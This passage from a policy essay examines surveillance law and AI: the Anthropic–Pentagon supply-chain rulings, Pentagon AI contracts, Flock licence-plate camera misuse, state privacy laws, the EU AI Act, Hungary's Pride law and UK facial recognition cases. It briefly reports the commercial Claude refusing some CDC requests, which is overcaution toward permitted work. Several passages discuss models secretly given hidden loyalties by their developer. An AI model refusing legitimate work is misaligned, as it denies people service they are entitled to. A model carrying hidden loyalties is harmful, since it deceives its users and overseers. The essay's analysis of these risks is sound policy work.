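| Other measures at issue | Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's boycott | None |
| Latest ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: upheld, 2–1 |

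Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in August. She held that the 2010 law deals with covert sabotage and that Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The government conceded that Hegseth had no authority to order the boycott. The Pentagon can still stop buying Claude under her ruling.

The D.C. Circuit deferred much more to the government. In April it refused to suspend the other designation. It contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals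 Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. In September Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk that the 2018 law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree,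 because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the conflict with Lin's ruling gives the judges another reason to rehear this one.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling supports keeping Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and its unrelated business with defence contractors. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon had nearly finished moving its classified work to other models.

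### Is retaliation against a supplier a civil liberties question?

A government that stops buying from a company is making an ordinary commercial choice, but the First Amendment becomes relevant when officials use the government's power to punish the company for what it said. To win its retaliation claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

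The government's best argument was that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without any penalty, and that the penalties came only after Anthropic refused a contract term. Lin answered by quoting the government's own documents. Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two limits had also been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised the company and cleared it for classified work.

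Lin's reasoning is convincing for the government-wide ban and the boycott, which went far beyond any risk to military systems. It is less convincing for the exclusion from military systems alone, because the Pentagon might have excluded even a supplier that quietly refused its terms. This leaves a gap in First Amendment protection, since a company that quietly declines to help with surveillance would find it harder to prove that officials punished it for speaking.

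Courts also give the government more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as an employer or buyer than when it regulates the public. Lin held that officials had acted as regulators because they tried to make an example of Anthropic for other companies. She thought Anthropic would also win under the looser test for employers and buyers. At the July hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

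Anthropic also made a due process claim. The government must normally explain its reasons and let a domestic company reply before declaring it a security threat and taking away its right to compete for contracts, unless the matter is urgent. Anthropic learned the factual grounds for its designation only after it sued. With an earlier chance to reply, it could have corrected the mistake behind Michael's main fear. Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

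The government eventually dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future model. The research on hidden loyalties suggests that such tampering is a real danger, but it applies to every AI supplier, and the government had no evidence that Anthropic planned it. Lin therefore found no basis for singling the company out. The D.C. Circuit majority thought that weighing the risks of a new technology was the defence secretary's job.

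The punishment also affected people outside Anthropic. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the punishment would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026) joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute in filing a brief supporting Anthropic. If the engineers who know best what a model can do are afraid to talk about it, voters and legislators will learn about new forms of surveillance later or not at all.

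### What OpenAI and seven other companies agreed to

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal and published some of the terms. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". The contract bars the models from directing autonomous weapons on their own "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This limit adds little, since existing policy does not require a person to approve every shot and the Pentagon can rewrite that policy. The original surveillance terms likewise relied mainly on the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and Pentagon directives, which leave data the government buys largely unprotected.

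After heavy criticism, OpenAI announced stronger wording in early March. The new wording forbids the Pentagon to use OpenAI's system "intentionally" for surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals" at home, and the ban covers deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. The company also said Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement before using its models.

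On a plain reading, this clause would stop a military office from buying the imagined city's location records and having an OpenAI model write a paragraph about each resident. No settled law does that. But critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected to words such as "intentionally" and "deliberate". The office could say that it was looking for foreign agents and that the model read a million Americans' records only incidentally, much as the government describes the American emails it collects under Section 702. The clause also begins with "consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it bans only what is already illegal.

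OpenAI replied that it does not depend on wording alone. It runs the models in its own cloud, controls their safety systems and keeps security-cleared staff involved. These arrangements could give it a better chance of noticing misuse than Anthropic had, since Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, but he was not a neutral judge, because OpenAI had just taken Anthropic's customer.

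In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle, SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) and the start-up Reflection. The agreements allow "lawful operational use" on classified networks. Most of the terms are secret. According to press reports, Google's contract states that its AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. The clause therefore states Google's preference but does not clearly allow the company to block these uses.

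### People the limits leave out

Anthropic and OpenAI both limited surveillance of Americans but not of foreigners. Neither clause protects a reporter in Nairobi or an opposition politician in Berlin, even if the Pentagon uses the same model to write the same kind of file about them.

There is a reasonable case for treating people at home differently from foreigners, because a government can arrest, tax and prosecute its own residents and can use surveillance of them to stay in power. Democracies also need intelligence about foreign armies and terrorists. But an American agency can harm foreigners too, by refusing them visas, passing their files to a hostile government or helping to select them as targets. Allied governments could also spy on each other's citizens and exchange the results, so limits that cover only a government's own citizens might not protect them.

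Foreigners could still have some protection, even if it is weaker. President Biden's 2022 order on signals intelligence required surveillance to be necessary and proportionate regardless of nationality, and it banned collection meant to suppress dissent. An AI contract or statute could apply the same minimum everywhere and add stricter rules at home.

### Who should decide?

One reason to let companies set limits is that they can act faster than Congress. A company can refuse on the day an agency asks, whereas by early December 2026 Congress had not enacted any of the surveillance bans introduced that year. Developers also know their systems' weaknesses. Anthropic's engineers have better evidence than a general does about how often Claude makes mistakes, even though the general may know far more about warfare than Amodei does.

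Refusal also has precedents in other fields. The American Medical Association's code of ethics forbids doctors to take part in executions, and in 2016 the drug company Pfizer restricted sales of seven products to keep them out of lethal injections. These refusals made executions harder to carry out but did not end them. Some states found other drugs or suppliers, and in 2024 Alabama executed a man with nitrogen gas.

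The main objection is that nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, made the case more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and refuse to work for it, but argued that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

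Two incidents give this argument some force. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. A commander facing incoming missiles should not have to call a company first. Earlier in 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic worked with the government on a fix. Clear limits agreed in advance avoid most of this uncertainty, because the Pentagon can plan around them and buy another model for the excluded work. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

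Companies can also easily give up their limits. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions during the negotiations, and in 2025 Google abandoned its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Even a company that keeps its terms may be unable to enforce them. Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon were purely contractual, and the company had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

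Company limits become less legitimate as they become more effective. Because eight other companies are willing to supply the Pentagon, Anthropic's refusal affects only its own business and does little to protect the public. If every capable developer refused the same use, the public would be much safer from it, but a handful of executives would have set national policy. A company is still right to refuse work it considers dangerous, but the country should not depend on its refusal, or on the goodwill of executives whose own power also needs limits.

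### Moving the limits into public law

Congress could settle the question for every supplier at once. If it passed Slotkin's ban on profiling people without an individual reason, Hegseth could keep "any lawful use" in every contract, but the phrase would no longer cover profiling a whole city. Neither the defence secretary nor a chief executive could waive the ban in a negotiation.

Suppliers would still need protection when they refuse an order they believe is illegal. The simplest protection would forbid the government from blacklisting a company, or canceling its other contracts, for refusing an unlawful use. But this would not have been enough for Anthropic, because the Pentagon said it wanted only lawful uses, and much of the surveillance that worried Anthropic may be lawful.

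A broader rule would separate buying from punishing. The government could end a contract over its terms and buy elsewhere, but it could not exclude the company from unrelated work or put pressure on its private customers. Congress could also amend both supply chain laws to require:

- evidence that the supplier, or someone who controls it, intends to do harm
- notice and a chance to reply before the designation takes effect, except in a real emergency
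- a risk assessment by an official who is not negotiating with the company

Pentagon regulations under the 2010 law already called for an assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. A clear statutory duty would be harder to ignore, and a court could enforce it without having to judge the military risk.

Congress should also decide whether the Defense Production Act lets a president order a company to remove limits from its AI. Hegseth threatened to use the act this way but never did, so no court has ruled on the question. If the act allows such orders, protection against blacklisting would help companies much less, because the government could force them to provide what they had refused to sell.

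A supplier could abuse these protections by threatening to withdraw its model in the middle of a war unless it got better terms. Congress could prevent this by protecting companies that state their limits before signing or give several months' notice of a change, but not those that cut off a lawful operation already under way.

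## How can the same limits bind private companies?

The US Constitution mostly restrains governments, a principle lawyers call the state action doctrine. A supermarket that films its customers, matches their faces to names and keeps the results for years does not violate the Fourth Amendment, though police who did the same might. In the *Civil Rights Cases* (1883), the Supreme Court held that the Fourteenth Amendment did not stop private innkeepers and theatre owners from turning Black customers away. Congress banned that discrimination by statute in 1964, and statutes are still the usual way to bind companies.

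The doctrine also lets the government use what private parties find. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the Court let prosecutors use papers that private individuals had stolen from a man's office, because no official had taken part in the theft. But a private party counts as the state when the government compels it to act, acts jointly with it, or gives it a job that only governments have traditionally done. In the imagined city, the Fourth Amendment applies if a detective asks a landlord to search a tenant's flat, but generally not if the landlord searches it for his own reasons and then phones the detective.

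### Flock's licence plate cameras

Police departments lease cameras from Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, and so do private customers such as homeowners' associations, apartment complexes and shopping centres. *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), a Washington Post investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that more than 120,000 cameras record 20 billion plate scans a month. AI reads the plates and lets officers search by description, such as a white minivan with bumper stickers. An officer can also type in a plate and, without a warrant, get a map of where the car has been.

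Courts disagree about whether police conduct a search when they use license plate cameras to track a car. In January 2026 a judge upheld the cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, which had photographed one plaintiff's car 475 times in four and a half months (WHRO, 2026). The judge left open whether a larger network could violate the Constitution. In October Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, threw out evidence from a deputy who had looked up a car, apparently just because it had a California plate, and received a month of its movements, with more than fifty sightings across several states. In November Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, found her reasoning unpersuasive (Sanders, 2026, in Newsweek). The law professor Matthew Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, sees the recent cases as a sign that such cameras are unconstitutional, but he wrote two weeks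 before the Alabama ruling.

Flock says that its customers own the data, but the ACLU found that the company's standard terms of February 2026 had dropped an earlier promise that it "shall not sell Customer Data". The terms also let Flock decide how customers access their data and keep using that data to improve its services after a city leaves. The default agreement that the ACLU of Massachusetts obtained let Flock share a department's data for "investigative purposes" even if the department had restricted sharing. In August Flock added a no-sale promise to its terms, and its chief legal officer said in *Building on Trust* (Haley, 2026) that it had never sold customer data. The new terms do not alter contracts that customers negotiated separately, so neighbouring cities that use the same cameras can have different rights over their data.

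In principle, each department chooses which other agencies may search its cameras. According to the Washington Senate Democrats' *Bill introduced to regulate Flock automatic license plate reader cameras* (2026), University of Washington researchers found that at least eight police agencies in the state appeared to have turned on sharing with the Border Patrol, which also had "back door" access to data from at least ten more. Flock denies having a contract with ICE, but local officers have looked up plates for ICE's immigration cases. Texas authorities looking for a woman they believed had ended her own pregnancy searched cameras as far away as Washington and Illinois. A city council that leases cameras to find stolen cars may never learn of such searches.

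### Officers who misused the cameras

The Post's investigation found at least 50 officers whom authorities had accused of, or charged with, misusing plate readers, 46 of them with Flock's system. In 26 cases, investigators said the officers had spied on current or former partners, a former partner's new partner, or women they wanted to meet. A Georgia police chief looked up his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times.

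Flock replied that such officers are a small share of its 140,000 active users. Fifty officers would be one in 2,800 users, but that counts only those who were caught. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*, a running list from a civil liberties law firm, notes that internal checks first uncovered only a few of the dozens of cases. Most came to light because victims complained. Officers who are caught may also go unpunished. Idaho's attorney general did not prosecute a sheriff who had repeatedly searched for his wife's car, partly because the state, which had passed a plate reader law in 2025, does not treat misuse of plate readers as a crime in itself.

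Accurate records can also harm people when police read too much into them. *U.S. Senators raise privacy alarms over nationwide AI camera network* (Figueroa, 2026) reports that Lindsey Isaacs, a Florida driver, spent 13 days in jail after a Flock camera photographed her black Dodge Durango three miles from a fatal crash, although a witness had described a maroon one.

### Congress, states and cities respond

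Isaacs told her story to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 23 September 2026. Its Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, had written to Flock in August that the company's internal policies were "in practice, the only safeguards" for hundreds of millions of Americans, according to Senator Hawley's office (2026). Flock's chief executive declined to testify. An Arizona sheriff said he had stopped using Flock's cameras because the company dismissed his questions about whether they could identify people.

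Senators of both parties were alarmed but had not agreed on a bill. Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026) describes at least four House bills. One would stop federal agencies from buying or running plate readers. Another would withhold some transport money from states that allow the readers to be used for anything other than collecting tolls and finding stolen vehicles or missing people. Meanwhile, the FBI was preparing to spend $36 million on a nationwide plate reader programme, according to the privacy group EPIC (2026).

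States have moved faster. Washington's law, signed in March 2026, limits police use of licence plate cameras to serious offences, stolen vehicles, wanted people and missing people, with some exceptions. It bans their use for immigration enforcement and requires police to delete the data after 21 days. The original bill would have allowed 72 hours, and the state's ACLU thought the final version too weak, according to Spokane Public Radio's *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (2026). Oregon also passed a law this year. Accounts of Florida's action differ. *Florida Becomes First State To Ban Flock Cameras* (Kenney, 2026) reported an outright ban, but *Florida Pulls Flock Cameras* (2026), from DeFlock The USA, a site that campaigns against the cameras, describes a narrower move to shut down those on state roads.

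Cities can cancel their contracts with Flock, a surveillance camera company. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports that Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026. That is still a small fraction of the more than 6,000 communities the company says it serves, and residents of a city that cancels still pass Flock cameras when they drive to a town that has kept them.

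In response to the backlash, Flock cut its default retention period from 30 days to seven, though existing customers may keep their old one. It also promised to require case codes and automated misuse detection by the end of the year. TechSpot's *Flock backs state rules for its license plate cameras* (2026) reports that the company still opposes warrant requirements, which it says would burden officers and make the cameras much less effective. Flock credits its cameras with helping to close about a million investigations and find 10,000 missing people in a year, according to Fortune (2026). These are the company's own figures, and they do not show how many cases police would have solved without the cameras.

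Requiring a case code would deter some officers, but a dishonest one can enter a false reason. In Wisconsin, an officer charged with misconduct had labelled searches for his girlfriend's car as "welfare" checks, according to the complaint. A warrant requires approval from a judge, who is outside the department. The Institute for Justice's model bill would require one for most searches of past movements. Live alerts for stolen cars and missing children would not need a warrant, so the cameras would remain useful for much of what they do now.

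### Lawsuits, deletion requests and the FTC

Illinois limits companies' use of biometric data through consent and lawsuits. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to get written consent before it collects someone's fingerprint or face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, without proving any further harm. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over automatic photo tagging and shut down its face recognition system in 2021. But damages can become excessive. In 2023 the state's highest court held that every scan was a separate violation, and the burger chain White Castle estimated that its employees' fingerprint scans could cost it $17 billion. The following year, legislators limited each person to one award.

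Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from websites and sold police a tool that finds other pictures of a face, often with a name attached. In 2022 it settled an ACLU lawsuit under the Illinois act by agreeing to stop selling access to most private businesses nationwide, and to Illinois police for five years. In March 2025 a judge approved a separate class settlement that gave people in the photographs a claim to 23% of the company, worth an estimated $52 million, instead of cash, so they benefit if Clearview sells more searches. Neither settlement stopped Clearview from selling to federal agencies, and the act exempts contractors working for Illinois's state and local governments. The act therefore did more to protect people from Clearview's private customers than from government agencies, which have the power to arrest them.

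California limits data brokers by letting residents have their data deleted. Its Delete Act of 2023 requires brokers to register with the state each year, and more than 500 have. Since January 2026, residents have been able to send a single deletion request to all of them through a state website. Brokers had to start processing the requests in August and must check for new ones at least every 45 days. A broker owes $200 a day for each request it ignores, so ignoring 100,000 requests for a month would cost it $600 million. A related law requires brokers to disclose whether they have sold data to the federal government, other states, police or AI developers in the past year.

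This is cheaper for people than suing, but they have to ask. If 50,000 residents of the imagined city asked, an agency could still buy records on the other 950,000. The act also does not cover copies that an agency has already bought, or the weather app that first collected the nurse's location, because she deals with the app directly.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act on its own initiative, and it has used its general power over unfair business practices against several location brokers. In January 2024 it banned X-Mode, which had collected data through the Muslim prayer app, from selling sensitive location data. A year later it finalised a similar order against Gravy Analytics, which claimed to process more than 17 billion location signals a day. But each order binds only the company it names, and the Gravy Analytics order has exceptions for national security and law enforcement,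 even though the company's subsidiary Venntel sold data to government agencies.

| Rule | Who starts the process | Main result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's biometric law | The people affected, in court | Large settlements; Clearview lost most private customers | Exempts government contractors |
| California's Delete Act | Residents, through a state website | One request reaches every registered broker | Protects only those who ask |
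| FTC orders | The regulator | Bans on selling sensitive locations | Covers one company at a time, with government exceptions |

Of the three laws, Illinois's has produced the most money and the clearest changes in business practice, so its private right to sue seems worth copying, with a sensible cap on damages. None of the three was mainly meant to stop companies from supplying the government, where the gap between private and public rules remains widest.

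### AI developers as holders of power

Companies have sometimes become powerful enough to capture the state or behave like one. Amodei gives the example of the East India Company, which collected taxes in Bengal from 1765 and later commanded an army larger than Britain's. He worries that neither governments nor companies can safely hold powerful AI alone. A developer could hide loyalties in the models it sells, or use its best model to out-argue regulators or plan election campaigns. A government that ran its benefits, courts and defences on one company's model might also hesitate to punish that company.

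That dependence does not look very deep yet. The Pentagon moved nearly all its classified work off Claude within about seven months of blacklisting Anthropic. But it had other suppliers, and switching would be much harder if one developer pulled far ahead.

Amodei's main check is to have qualified third parties test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a model that failed. These tests would catch some dangerous products, but none is designed to detect a chief executive using a safe model to gain political power. The audits for hidden loyalties that Davidson and his co-authors proposed would be more relevant to that risk. The government could also use its blocking power against critics, as it arguably used the supply chain label. Amodei asks for protection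 against political favouritism but does not explain how it would work.

He also wants separation of powers inside companies, and cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as an example. Its trustees hold no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its board. However, Anthropic has acknowledged that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows AI companies, argued in 2024 that this might leave the trust powerless, because Anthropic had not published how large the supermajority must be.

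OpenAI's experience supports the critics. Its non-profit board had full legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and used it in November 2023. Investors objected, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The board may have judged Altman wrongly, but the episode suggests that formal power over a company has little effect when employees and investors side with the executive. A trust is still better than nothing, because it allows people without shares to ask questions. But it cannot replace a regulator, because the company's shareholders cannot amend a regulator's powers.

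Outsiders also need to hear from staff. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars large developers from punishing certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks. The act defines those risks mainly by deaths and property damage, so it might not protect an engineer who reported that a model secretly favoured its developer's preferred political candidates. Congress could protect all staff and contractors who report catastrophic risks, hidden loyalties in models or unlawful political use.

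Illinois's SB 315 will require annual outside audits of the largest developers from 2028. Audits can cover unreleased models, which a test before public release might miss. Their weakness is that the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, the year before the energy company collapsed in an accounting scandal. A public body could instead assign the auditors and collect the fees.

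### Where equal treatment makes sense

Only the state can imprison someone, so some limits on the state would make little sense for companies. For example, a shop should not need a judge's permission to keep a customer's receipts. Companies also have constitutional rights, including a right to free speech that a government agency cannot claim when it profiles a city. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale and marketing use of doctors' prescribing records, because it burdened the speech of some companies and not others. A broad ban on private analysis would face the same objection.

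But companies can shut people out. In 2022, face recognition at Radio City Music Hall in New York flagged a lawyer who was accompanying her daughter's Girl Scout troop, and staff turned her away because her firm was suing a company under the same ownership. She lost an evening out, but a bank, a landlord or the only AI service good enough for her work would do far more harm by using the same technique. The right to an explanation and an appeal should depend on how badly someone needs the service and how easily they can find another. Security rules and access logs make sense for both companies and governments, because a stalker could misuse the records of either.

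The strictest rules should apply when the government obtains privately held data. Washington's new law requires police to get a warrant before they obtain license plate data from private vendors, according to the American Immigration Council and IRIS. A homeowners' association in the state can still film the road outside its gate.

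## What have other democracies enacted?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, restricts how both companies and public authorities may use AI. It applies directly in all 27 member states and bans several practices, whereas the US Congress has so far only debated such bans. Britain has no equivalent law, and its police use facial recognition to search crowds for wanted people under general laws and their own policies. The European Court of Human Rights can rule against Britain or any EU member state, but only after somebody brings a case.

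### What the AI Act bans

Article 5 of the Act originally banned eight practices, which Modulos' *EU AI Act prohibited practices* (2025) lists. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025. Most of them cover both the company that sells a system and the customer that uses it. Four matter especially for state power, apart from the ban on live facial recognition:

- **Social scoring.** Nobody may use AI to rate people over time by their behaviour or personality if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did.
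- **Predicting crime from a profile.** Police may not use AI to assess the risk that someone will offend if the assessment rests solely on profiling or personality traits.
- **Scraping faces.** Nobody may build a facial recognition database by indiscriminately copying images from the internet or security cameras, which is how Clearview built its product.
- **Sorting people by their bodies.** Nobody may use faces or other biometric data to infer a person's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation, though police keep an exception for categorising biometric data.

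These bans might not stop a European police force from writing the million paragraphs about the imagined city, because phone locations are not biometric data and a paragraph is not a score. If the force predicted crimes, it could add one fact about each person and argue that the prediction no longer rested "solely" on a profile. The rule on lawful dissent in Slotkin's bill has the same weakness.

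The EU's older data protection law, a 2016 directive, would do more. It lets police process personal data only when they need it for a task assigned to them by law, and data revealing religion or health only when strictly necessary. A police force would struggle to show that recording every resident's prayers and hospital visits was strictly necessary.

Neither law would restrain an intelligence agency doing the same work. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a contractor runs them. If an intelligence agency lent its system to police for a burglary investigation, the Act would apply to the police's use.

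### Live facial recognition

The Act's most detailed ban covers police use of "real-time remote biometric identification" in places open to the public, which in practice mostly means cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. The Act allows three exceptions. Police may use the technology to look for missing people and victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to respond to a "specific, substantial and imminent threat" to life or safety, or to a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to find someone suspected of a serious crime, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. The crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years and appear on a list that includes murder, rape and armed robbery.

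These exceptions do not give police any power by themselves. A member state must first pass a law permitting the use, and it may choose a stricter law or none. Suppose one has done so, and police are looking for a kidnapped girl who may be in a railway station:

1. They assess the effect on people's rights and register the system in an EU database.
2. They ask a judge, or an independent authority whose decisions bind them, to approve the search for a limited time and place.
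3. If they cannot wait, they may switch the cameras on and ask within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop at once and delete everything.
4. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and may not take action with legal consequences against anyone on the strength of a match alone.

This is close to a US warrant. The one large difference is that the judge approves a search for a specific person, but the cameras check everyone in the station to find her. The Act allows that intrusion for a short list of purposes, but an American court would still have to decide whether the Fourth Amendment permits it.

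A company that breaks one of the Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the Act lets each member state decide how far to fine its own public authorities, including the police. A government that wanted its police to ignore a ban could therefore also exempt them from fines, although the European Commission could still take that government to the EU's Court of Justice.

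### What the 2026 amendments changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the resulting Regulation 2026/1744 came into force on 27 July 2026. The regulation kept the existing bans and added two, on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. According to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator, both apply from 2 December 2026, bringing the total to ten.

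The amendments also postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes much of the AI used in policing, migration and welfare. Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

That delay matters for facial recognition because the Act treats recorded footage much more leniently than live cameras. Police may run the software on recorded footage, but the high-risk rules will generally require a judge or similar authority to approve a search for a suspect within 48 hours. The rules will also bar searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. These main limits on recorded footage don't apply until December 2027, although the Act's ban on live use is already in force.

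### Hungary's Pride law

Hungary tested this distinction in March 2025, six weeks after the bans took effect, when its parliament passed three amendments within 24 hours. They let police forbid Pride marches, punish people who attended anyway, and use facial recognition to identify suspects in every kind of petty offence. Previously police could use it only for petty offences punishable by detention, as Liberties' *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* explains. Someone who joined a banned march risked a fine of up to €500, according to eucrim's *Hungary*.

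Police would clearly break Article 5 if they matched faces live. Attending a banned march is not on the list of serious crimes, and AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group, pointed out that prosecuting misdemeanours is not one of the exceptions. But Hungarian police submit still images, which the national forensic institute compares with a government database, so the government could call the matching retrospective.

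Suppose an officer photographs a woman at the march at 3 p.m. If the database returns her name at 3:10, while she is still in the crowd, the officer can stop her there, but if he submits the photograph on Monday, he can only post her a fine. The Act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays, so that police can't escape the ban by waiting a few minutes, but it doesn't specify how long a short delay is. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a delay becomes significant once the person has probably left the place. Liberties argued that police now had a direct connection to the system and could identify people fast enough to count as real-time. This is a sound reading of what the system could do, but it does not establish that police used it that way. The Monday search would have fallen outside the ban.

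The Commission took the same view but did not settle the legal question. A spokesperson said that legality would depend on whether police used real-time or retrospective software, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025) reports that three civil liberties groups urged the Commission in September 2025 to begin proceedings against Hungary before a Pride march in the city of Pécs. No case under the AI Act appears to have followed. Budapest's march had gone ahead in June despite a police ban, and police later said they would take no action against attendees, so no marcher had a fine to challenge in court.

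The EU won a different case in 2026, when its Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 "child protection" law on which the Pride ban rested breached data protection law and the EU's founding values, according to ILGA-Europe's *Infringement ruling tests whether Magyar will put pro-EU commitments into practice*. But Hungary changed course only after voters had removed Prime Minister Viktor Orbán in the April election. His successor, Péter Magyar, let the June 2026 march proceed without restrictions, according to Lavers's *Tens of thousands participate in post-Orbán Budapest Pride march* (2026). The organisers counted at least 50,000 people. The amendment written to ban the event was still in force that day, but police did not use it, according to HVG's *Itt vannak a legjobb képek* (2026).

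On 13 October Hungary's parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBT provisions of the 2021 law (Hürriyet Daily News, *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation*, 2026). The ban on assemblies is defined by the content that law prohibited (ILGA-Europe, *Annual Review 2026 Hungary*, 2026), so police probably now have little ground for banning a Pride march. But reports of the vote mention no change to the separate facial recognition law. Unless parliament has amended it too, police can still use facial recognition to identify jaywalkers or people at any other banned march.

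### British police and the Bridges case

British police park a van with cameras in a shopping street and load a watchlist of people they are looking for. Software turns each passing face into numbers and compares them with the list. If it finds a likely match, an officer looks at the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person. The system deletes the other faces almost immediately.

The UK Parliament has passed no statute specifically on police use of facial recognition, though it has set rules for taking and keeping DNA and fingerprints, as the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework* notes. Police instead rely on their general common-law powers, subject to data protection, equality and human rights law, national guidance and each force's own policy.

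Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police after its facial recognition cameras probably scanned him twice, once while he was shopping and once at a protest outside an arms fair. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour. The force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, so the interference with his privacy was not "in accordance with the law". The force had also not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. But the court did not find the scans disproportionate, and it accepted that police had the power to make them. Forces could continue once they had written better policies.

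Shaun Thompson, a community worker, and Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the London Metropolitan Police's September 2024 policy on live facial recognition. Officers had stopped Thompson in central London after the software mistook him for his brother, who was on a watchlist, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. The claimants argued that the new policy still gave officers too much choice over when, where and against whom they used the cameras. Two High Court judges rejected that argument on 21 April 2026, according to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026). They held that the policy respected the rights to privacy, expression and assembly, as Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* reported. The claimants planned to appeal.

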